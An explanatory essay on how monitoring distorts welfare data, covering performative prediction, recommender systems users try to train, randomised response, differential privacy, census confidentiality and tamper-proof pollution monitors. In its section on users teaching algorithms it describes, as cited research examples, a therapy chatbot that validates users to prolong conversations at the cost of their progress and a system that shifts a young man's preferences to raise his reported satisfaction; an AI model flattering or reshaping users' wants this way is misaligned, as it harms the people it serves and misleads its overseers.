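Phones and watches can collect unobtrusive measures on a huge scale. They can record when people sleep, how far they walk, how often they leave home and how fast their hearts beat. Most people can't change their resting pulse at will, but they can distort the data by leaving the watch in a drawer or lending it to a more active friend.

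The larger difficulty is knowing what the signals mean. Someone who stops going out in the evening may be depressed, or she may have a new baby. A fast pulse could come from fear, exercise or good news. In Nairobi, phone records were a poor guide even to people's incomes, which are much easier to define than contentment. A sensor may also measure its own effect. If wearing one makes an employee anxious, the stress reading is correct, but her employer would be wrong to blame her workload.

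Emotion recognition has both problems. Bellet and Frijters reported 80% accuracy in 2019, but that was for identifying the emotion on a face, which may not be the emotion the person feels. Suppose a care home films its residents, 70% of whom are content, and uses software that always identifies correctly who is smiling. At first the residents don't know what the software looks for, but later they learn that the home gives more freedom to people who smile.

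| | Content residents smile | Unhappy residents smile | Chance that a smiling resident is content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before they know | 60% of the time | 20% of the time | 88% |
| After they know | 65% of the time | 55% of the time | 73% |

The last column shows the share of all smiles that come from content residents. Before the residents know, this is (0.7 × 0.60) ÷ (0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20), or 88%. Afterwards, recording smiles adds little, because staff could assume every resident was content and be right 70% of the time without looking at the cameras. Better software can't help, because the software already identified smiles perfectly.

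Software that could tell a forced smile from a spontaneous one would help, at least until people learned to smile more convincingly. Combining many signals would probably help more, because people can easily smile for a camera but would find it much harder to sleep eight hours, go for walks and write cheerful emails as well. The Nairobi experiment partly supports this, since people in it found complicated patterns harder to change than simple counts.

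Collecting more kinds of data, such as sleep and correspondence, seems the most promising technical answer for an observer that only wants to know the truth, but it has an obvious drawback for one that cares about people's welfare. An unhappy resident who used to manage only her face now has to manage her sleep and correspondence too, and the residents who fail will be those with the least energy for it.

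### Predictions that change the people

If people adapt to a model, its owner can train it again on their new behaviour. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this retraining in a 2020 paper on performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. A traffic app does this when its forecast of a clear road leads thousands of drivers to take that road.

Their central idea is stability. A model is stable if no other model would make smaller errors on the population as it behaves under that model:

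average error of the stable model ≤ average error of any other model, both measured on people who are reacting to the stable model

When retraining reaches such a point, it stops changing the model, because the latest data support the model that produced them. The child-protection service's settled weight of 0.68 was one example. Retraining may not settle if people react too strongly, as when that weight swung back and forth. People's welfare isn't part of the definition, so a stable model can be good or bad for them.

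Suppose the care home replaces its smile detector with a model that predicts the mood score, from 0 to 10, that each resident will display next month. Half the residents have a true welfare of 7 and half have 4. At first, each resident's displayed score equals his true welfare on average, but is a point higher in good months and a point lower in bad ones. The model learns each resident's average, so its predictions are typically off by one point.

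The home then gives extra freedom to residents whose predicted score is close to 8. Every resident now has a reason to look like an 8 every month. Suppose that between one retraining and the next, residents halve the distance between their display and 8, in good months and bad.

| | Display when true welfare is 7 | Display when true welfare is 4 | Average display | Typical error | Average true welfare |
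|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 7.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.00 | 5.5 |
| After one retraining | 7.5 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| After two | 7.8 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| After three | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 0.13 | 5.5 |

The model's error halves each time, and the average display rises towards 8. Eventually the model predicts that everyone will display an 8, and it is always right. Apart from the extra freedom, the residents are no better off than when the home started, and some are probably tired from performing.

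A model can look less accurate over time because it leads to help that works. Suppose another home's model identifies 100 residents as likely to be distressed next month, and 80 of them would be without help. The staff visit all 100, and the visits prevent half of the distress. Only 40 residents are then distressed, so the model appears to have been right 40% of the time, even though 80% of the residents it identified would have been distressed without the visits. If the home chose its models by accuracy alone, it would prefer one that had no effect on residents, or one that led them all to display an 8.

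The home could correct this by withholding visits from a few residents at random and comparing them with the rest, though it might reasonably hesitate to do that to people in distress. The comparison would also need an accurate measure of distress, because residents who knew what the home hoped to find could perform during the experiment too.

### Users who teach the algorithm

People sometimes adapt to a model without meaning to deceive it. Some users of music and video services avoid clicking on something they would enjoy because they don't want to see more of it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) cites studies by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues that found empirical evidence of this kind of strategic behaviour. Haupt's group also showed that users tend to exaggerate what distinguishes them from people with other tastes.

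Shirali models a user who chooses deliberately whether to start something, but whose impulses determine how long she continues. In one of his examples, she wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Once she starts playing his songs, she keeps listening. The service earns more from long sessions, so it has a reason to keep offering them.

To change this, she has to refuse often enough to make the singer a bad bet for the service. In Shirali's model, that means accepting him less often than this ratio:

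highest acceptance rate = average length of a calm session ÷ average length of a session with the singer

If calm sessions last four songs and sessions with the singer last ten, she must accept him less than 40% of the time. Every time she refuses, she misses some music she would have liked, so the effort is worthwhile only if she cares enough about future recommendations. Users who look far enough ahead get what they really want, while the others end up serving the algorithm's goal. A small, tedious signal, such as an extra click to reject a song, makes it much easier for users to get what they want.

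This reactivity can make the record more informative, because the user changes her behaviour to show what she wants on reflection. But it can mislead anyone who treats the record as natural behaviour. A researcher who counted plays would conclude that she no longer liked the singer. It also means that patient users will shape the system more than impulsive or exhausted ones, so the system may have the least information about the people it serves worst.

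The stakes are higher in another of Shirali's examples, a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even when this delays their progress. To teach the chatbot to be more useful, a user would have to end conversations that felt comforting. Someone in distress may not manage that, and her long conversations would suggest that she was satisfied.

A system can also change what people want, in which case even sincere answers may not settle whether they are better off. Micah Carroll and colleagues examined this problem in 2024. Suppose a young man hopes to become a musician, and a system that wants him to be satisfied gradually gets him interested in undemanding games. A year later he truthfully reports an 8, up from a 5. His life has improved by his current standards, but by his earlier ones the system has led him away from what mattered. Asking him again in private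 wouldn't help, because he isn't hiding anything. People also change their minds for good reasons, so the system can't just treat his old wishes as the real ones. It would need a view about which influences are acceptable, which more welfare data can't provide.

### When nobody is unwatched

Nearly every attempt to measure a distortion in people's behaviour has relied on cases where people were watched less. The Taiwanese hospital had secret observers, and the researchers in Nairobi had weeks in which phone use didn't affect the payment. Yang had Twitter posts and posts from before the censorship rules. Each comparison gave an estimate of what people do when they aren't performing.

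Universal monitoring removes this baseline. A recorded average of 7 could reflect a true welfare of 7 with no distortion, or a true welfare of 5 that fear inflates by two points. Secret observation doesn't help distinguish these cases when people assume they are always watched, because they behave the same way whether or not they can see an observer.

The observer could try to estimate the baseline by varying how closely it watches. Suppose it finds these averages in three similar towns:

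| Cameras per street | Recorded welfare |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 |

A straight line through these figures suggests that a town without cameras would record 6.0. But the first camera may matter much more than the second or third, since it changes a private street into a watched one. If the first camera adds two points, the figure without cameras would be 4.5, even though the figures from the three towns would be the same. Telling which estimate is right would require data from a town without cameras, whose residents believed there were none.

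Data from before the monitoring offer another baseline, but that baseline goes out of date. If a country's average score was 6.0 in the last survey before universal monitoring and is 7.0 ten years later, people may be happier, more frightened, or both. Someone who grew up under the cameras may not know how she would behave without them.

Farrell draws a related conclusion from the Twitter result: authoritarian governments secretly depend on freer countries for accurate information. This reminded one of his readers of an old joke about planned economies, in which communism sweeps the world but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist so that they can find out what things cost. An optimiser that relied on surveillance data would also need a source of information outside its surveillance. The more of people's lives it monitored, the fewer such sources would remain, and it would have a constant incentive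 to monitor those too, because they would hold the least distorted data left.

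## What could keep welfare data honest?

Several safeguards can make welfare data more honest, but most work only while the observer's power is limited. When Chinese cities began to monitor air pollution automatically, the levels they reported jumped by 35%, probably because local officials had been altering the figures. In the Netherlands, people who had committed benefit fraud were more willing to admit it when a survey disguised the meaning of each answer. Laws that keep statistics away from the police can also help, but only if people trust them, and governments can change those laws.

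### Letting a coin answer for you

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing the truth about themselves. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 1,000 employees feel hopeless, and the true number is 200. Each employee tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

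| | Say "yes" | Say "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 who feel hopeless | 150 | 50 |
| 800 who don't | 200 | 600 |
| Everyone | 350 | 650 |

The company knows that the second toss makes a quarter of all employees say "yes", and that half of them answer truthfully. So it can work backwards:

estimated share = (share saying "yes" − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = (0.35 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 0.20

This is the right answer, yet only 43% of the people who said "yes" feel hopeless, and any of them can say they gave that answer because of the coin. The method is less precise than a direct question answered honestly, because real coins rarely land this evenly. If these 1,000 people were a random sample from a much larger workforce, the estimate for that workforce would typically miss by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for honest answers to a direct question. The company would need to ask almost six times as many people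 to get the same precision.

Differential privacy applies the same idea more generally. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) describes it as a mathematical way to measure and limit the risk to each person's privacy. In the coin survey, people who feel hopeless say "yes" 75% of the time and the others 25%, so neither answer is ever more than three times as likely from one group as from the other. Differential privacy sets a limit of this kind on anything an organisation releases:

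chance of a result given her true answer ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result given any other answer

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. In the coin survey, e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1. If ε were 0, the results would not depend on anybody's answers and would be useless.

Statistical offices usually collect the true answers and add random numbers to the totals before publishing them. An office might report 14 unemployed people in a street that has 12. An error of two hardly matters in a city of 100,000, so this method is much more accurate than having everyone toss coins. But it protects people only from readers of the tables. The office still has all the true answers, so someone who fears the office is safer with the coin.

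Even the coin protects her less each time she uses it. If the company repeats the survey every week with fresh tosses, after 20 weeks an employee who always feels hopeless will have said "yes" about 15 times, and one who never does about 5 times. A system that asked about her mood several times a day could work out her true answer within a week.

### Do people tell the truth when a coin protects them?

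To test whether randomised response makes people more honest, researchers need to know the truth already. Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues studied people whom the authorities had already caught committing social security fraud. The interviewers didn't know that these people had been caught, and the people didn't know that the researchers knew. 75% denied the fraud face to face, and 81% denied it on a computer. With two versions of randomised response, 51% and 54% denied it, so the method helped a lot, but more than half still lied.

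These figures come from *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004), which found six studies of this kind. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response and 49% with other methods. In two of the studies, however, randomised response did worse than an ordinary interview, with 43% of answers wrong instead of 40% in one, and 28% instead of 16% in the other.

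Mississippi's 2011 referendum on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception provided a larger test. A poll the day before found that 44% of likely voters planned to oppose the amendment, but 57.6% voted against it. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, phoned people in 19 counties who, according to official records, had voted. Direct questions underestimated opposition by more than 20 points in most of these counties. List experiments came closer to the actual result, and randomised response came closer still. Only about 5% of the people they tried to reach took part, so some of the error may reflect who answered, though the researchers adjusted for this.

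A total can be right even when many individual answers are wrong, because the errors can cancel. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann therefore checked individual answers against what people had done. They offered thousands of online workers a $2 bonus for correctly predicting the roll of a die, and let the workers report whether they had succeeded. About a quarter cheated. When asked directly, 10% of the cheaters admitted it, and two standard versions of randomised response did not significantly raise that share.

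A newer version, the crosswise model, raised the figure to almost 30%. It asks people a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February, and they say only whether their two answers are the same or different. But the model also wrongly counted about 11% of the honest players as cheaters, so overall it was no more accurate than asking directly.

Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, found the same fault in a German health survey. According to the crosswise model, 8% of participants had received a donated organ and 5% had suffered from Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The true figures were close to zero. Random answers from 16% of participants would have been enough to produce the 8%. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) cites studies in which 2% to 19%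 of people admitted answering at random.

Another problem is that some people won't say "yes" just because a coin tells them to, as they don't want to incriminate themselves falsely. In Höglinger and Jann's study, so many people seem to have refused, with almost nothing to lose, that one version produced a negative rate of cheating among honest players. This problem would probably get worse as an observer gained power, because the coin protects people only from an observer who needs proof. If the company in the example moved everybody who said "yes" to a worse job, it would punish 200 employees for the way their coins had landed, and nearly everyone would say "no" in the next survey.

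### Walls between statistics and the police

A legal promise of confidentiality is meant to remove the consequences of answering honestly. American law forbids the Census Bureau to disclose anyone's details and bars the government from using them for immigration enforcement or prosecutions. Truthout's *Confidentiality Laws Limit Trump Administration’s Search for Citizenship Data* explains that employees who break their oath of secrecy risk up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

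These protections have failed before. In 1942, Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war, and the Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, which the army used when it forced those on the West Coast into camps. Removing names from the counts did not protect anyone, because the army only needed to know which neighbourhoods to go to. Differential privacy might not have helped either, because it limits what a table reveals about one person, but the table can still be accurate about a whole group.

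In June 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the bureau, banned it from adding random noise to its statistics. The bureau must now prefer "coarsening", which means publishing less detail, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) reports that officials said noise erodes trust because it is hard to explain. They have a point, since a protection can't reassure people who don't understand it.

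But the bureau had adopted differential privacy because faster computers and commercial data had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous tables, as NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports. Suppose one table shows that 12 people in a village are poor, and another shows that 11 of them are under 80. If only one woman in the village is 80 or older, and no men are, anyone who knows her can tell that she is poor. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users expects the order to mean less privacy, less usable data, or both.

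The order does not let the police read anybody's census form. By its own account, the Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election* (2026), published that August, did not let them do so either. It linked voter records to government files and counted over 24,000 apparent noncitizens among more than 128 million voters, but it states that the team saw no names, and it gives only rounded totals. Richer (2026), in *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*, objects that the bureau had never before investigated alleged voting crimes. Rounded totals may not reassure someone deciding whether to fill in a census form.

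Health records have lost more of their protection. The government had assured people applying for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, that it wouldn't use their information for immigration enforcement. *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, describes how the Trump administration reversed that policy and moved to share the data with immigration officers. A court has limited what the administration may share about people in 22 states and barred it from sharing anything about those who are in the country lawfully. But KFF doubts that the government can identify these people from the data.

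### Why people have to believe the promise

A promise of confidentiality does little for the data if people doubt it, even when the government keeps it. The Census Bureau tested a citizenship question in 2019, when its confidentiality law was fully in force. NPR's *A new study quantifies how a citizenship question would likely hurt census* (2025) reports J. David Brown and Misty Heggeness's analysis of the results. Households where someone probably lacked legal status were already less likely to respond than households containing only white, non-Hispanic people born in the United States, and the question widened the gap by more than two percentage points. Households that did respond were also more likely to leave somebody off the form. In October 2026, the government was considering the same question for the 2030 census, according to Hardy's *Counted* (2026).

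Even a small doubt about who will see an answer can discourage honesty. Suppose an honest answer would bring a mother about $5 worth of better local services, but would cost her $50,000 if immigration officers saw it. She has reason to answer honestly only if she thinks the chance of their seeing it is below 1 in 10,000. If the government could also take away her home and benefits, bringing her loss to $150,000, the chance would have to be below 1 in 30,000. So a government that becomes more powerful also has to become more trustworthy to keep getting the same answers.

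Another approach is to arrange the data so that people need to take less on trust. Campbell described a way for researchers to learn whether a job programme had raised people's incomes. They would divide the participants and a comparison group into lists of 8 to 14 people, label the lists with random letters, and send them to the tax office. The office would remove one person at random from each list and return only the average and spread of the remaining incomes. The researchers would never see an individual's income, and the tax office wouldn't know who had been in the programme. This works because separate institutions hold the two files. If a surveillance-fed optimiser owned both, nobody else could stop it from linking them.

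Campbell also wanted researchers to evaluate policies, never individual officials or welfare recipients. He thought this was morally right, but admitted it was also partly "cowardice", because people whose careers or interests are at stake can sabotage a study. His rule would give people less reason to manipulate the data, but it would also prevent observers from using the data to decide who needs help.

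### Machines, surprise visits and outsiders

Independent checks work best against officials who alter other people's records. China introduced automatic air monitors because the central government suspected local tampering. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after the switch. Cities switched on different days, so a national change in the weather or the economy can't easily explain the results. Reported levels of PM10, a kind of fine dust, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about 26% too low.

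Greenstone and colleagues also found that poorer and more polluted cities had under-reported more, which fits tampering better than the possibility that the new instruments simply gave higher readings. The old figures had therefore understated the gap between the dirtiest cities and the clean ones. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so the false figures had probably discouraged them from protecting themselves.

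The improvement may not last, because people who buy and maintain monitoring machines can still be bribed. Slides discussing a later study, *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, describe new collusive ties that formed through procurement and led to more under-reporting.

Surprise inspections don't require a machine in every place. Suppose a factory saves £1,000 a day by switching off its filters. If pollution monitors run every sixth day on a published schedule, as many in America do, the factory can switch its filters on for that day. If inspectors picked the same number of days at random and kept them secret, any fine above £6,000 would make cheating unprofitable. Even if some factories took the risk, the average pollution on inspected days would be close to the true average, because factories couldn't prepare for the inspections.

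Unannounced observation is less useful for measuring how people feel, because care home residents who never know when someone is watching have a reason to look cheerful all day.

Outsiders can also notice problems that insiders have reason to ignore. An outside evaluator caught the contractors in Texarkana teaching the test, and Campbell reports that the teachers' union served as watchdog in a later experiment in Seattle. The union was not neutral about contractors doing teachers' work, but that may have made it a better watchdog, because it had no reason to want the contractors to succeed.

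Giving central government more power can strengthen checks on local officials, as it did in China, but it can also weaken checks on central government. In August 2026, the US Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). The change shows that a department can rewrite the rules meant to protect its statisticians from such interference, though it doesn't prove that anyone has altered a figure.

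### Several indicators instead of one

Campbell hoped that several imperfect indicators would be harder to corrupt than one, but noted that Ridgway had doubted it in a 1956 essay on performance measures. Extending the earlier model of manipulation suggests when each would be right. Suppose the child-protection service replaces its single score with the average of ten, and a parent has to work separately at improving each one. Adding a point to one score now raises the average by only a tenth of a point, so she raises each score by only a tenth as much as she would have raised the single score, and the average is only a tenth as distorted. But an official who can change all ten at once in a spreadsheet has as much reason to do so as he had to change the single score.

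Phone users in Nairobi found complicated patterns harder to change than simple counts. But extra poverty indicators can worsen the targeting of benefits when corruptible officials apply the rules. Relying on complicated patterns could also fail if a frightened parent acts cheerful in everything she does.

Changing the indicators should work similarly. If the service collected all ten scores, then picked one at random and used only that one, parents would again have a tenth of the reason to improve each score. This would work only if parents believed the service would never look at the other nine.

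Indicators are most useful together when the people who supply them want opposite results. Suppose residents who hope for more funding rate a clinic's service at 4, while its managers rate it at 7. If residents have no reason to overrate the service and managers have no reason to underrate it, the truth is somewhere in between, and a growing gap suggests that someone is exaggerating more. This protection fails if residents start to fear the managers, because both groups will then overrate the service.

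Another check, based on Höglinger and Diekmann's questions about rare diseases, is to ask something with a known answer. A council could ask residents how satisfied they were with a park that had never opened. If 30% said they were very satisfied, the council would know that some of its other good ratings came from politeness, fear or carelessness. The check would stop working once people heard about it.

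Campbell also recommended collecting the opinions of staff, clients and their families. When these contradict the numbers, he would distrust the numbers until somebody understood why. This takes more work than adding another indicator, but a nurse might quickly explain why all the indicators are wrong.

### Leaving, refusing and complaining

Some evidence is hard to fake because people have to give something up to provide it. It can be useful even when people know they are being watched, unlike unobtrusive measures such as the wear on museum tiles. Suppose Aldham and Brayford both record an average welfare of 7.5, but 3% of Aldham's residents move away each year and 9% of Brayford's do. Hardly anyone would move house to influence a statistic, so the difference deserves attention. People may be leaving Brayford because they are unhappy there, or because it has a university and students leave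 when they graduate. The poorest residents may also be the least able to move, however unhappy they are.

This evidence is less reliable when leaving is difficult. If Brayford's council made people apply for permission to move, the rate might fall to 1% without anyone becoming happier. Far fewer people left East Germany after its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, but the drop didn't show that they were content. An observer whose influence reached every country would lose this evidence, because people would have nowhere else to go.

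Letting people refuse gives them an easy way to object. When they can switch off a monitor or leave a form blank without penalty, the number who do so gives a rough idea of how much they distrust it. The missing answers in Brown and Heggeness's study made the census less complete, but they also showed where people were afraid. If the authorities treated blank forms as suspicious, frightened people would give false answers instead, and the observer would have neither accurate data nor a sign of their fear.

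Complaints are more informative because they describe what is wrong, but they need protection from the people accused in them. If every complaint also went to an independent office, and the complainant received a numbered copy, police departments would find it much riskier to raise their clearance rates by leaving complaints out.

Better protection makes the number of complaints harder to interpret, though. Suppose 1,000 care home residents have been mistreated and 5% of them complain. If a new law protects them and 20% complain, the total rises from 50 to 200 with no increase in mistreatment. An observer that tried to minimise complaints would conclude that the law had made things worse. It would do better to investigate each complaint than to count them.

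### The trouble with promising not to punish

An observer has the most reason to promise confidentiality before people answer, and to break that promise once it has their answers. Medicaid applicants, for example, gave their details under one policy and couldn't take them back when the government changed it.

Good intentions don't remove this problem. Suppose a system that cares about children runs an anonymous survey, and one child writes that her stepfather beats her. The system can identify her from her writing style. It would have a very strong reason to do so and send help, and it might be right to. But other children would soon learn that the survey wasn't anonymous. Some would speak up to get the same help, while others would stay silent for fear of what would happen to their families.

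The observer could make its promise more credible by giving up the ability to break it. It could delete names, let a separate institution hold the data, or accept a court's authority, as the US government has had to do over some of the Medicaid records. Each of these steps depends on something the observer doesn't control. A court can't make the promise credible if the observer can ignore its rulings, and deleting a file reassures only people who believe there is no copy. Promising to give the data less weight than they deserve could also reduce manipulation if people believed it, but outsiders would find that promise even harder to check.

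Letting people flip a coin in private to decide whether to answer truthfully requires the least trust, because the observer never learns whether a given answer is true. But this also prevents the observer from finding the people who need help, so a system designed to help individuals would have a reason to drop the method. It also works only if no camera in the room can see how the coin lands.
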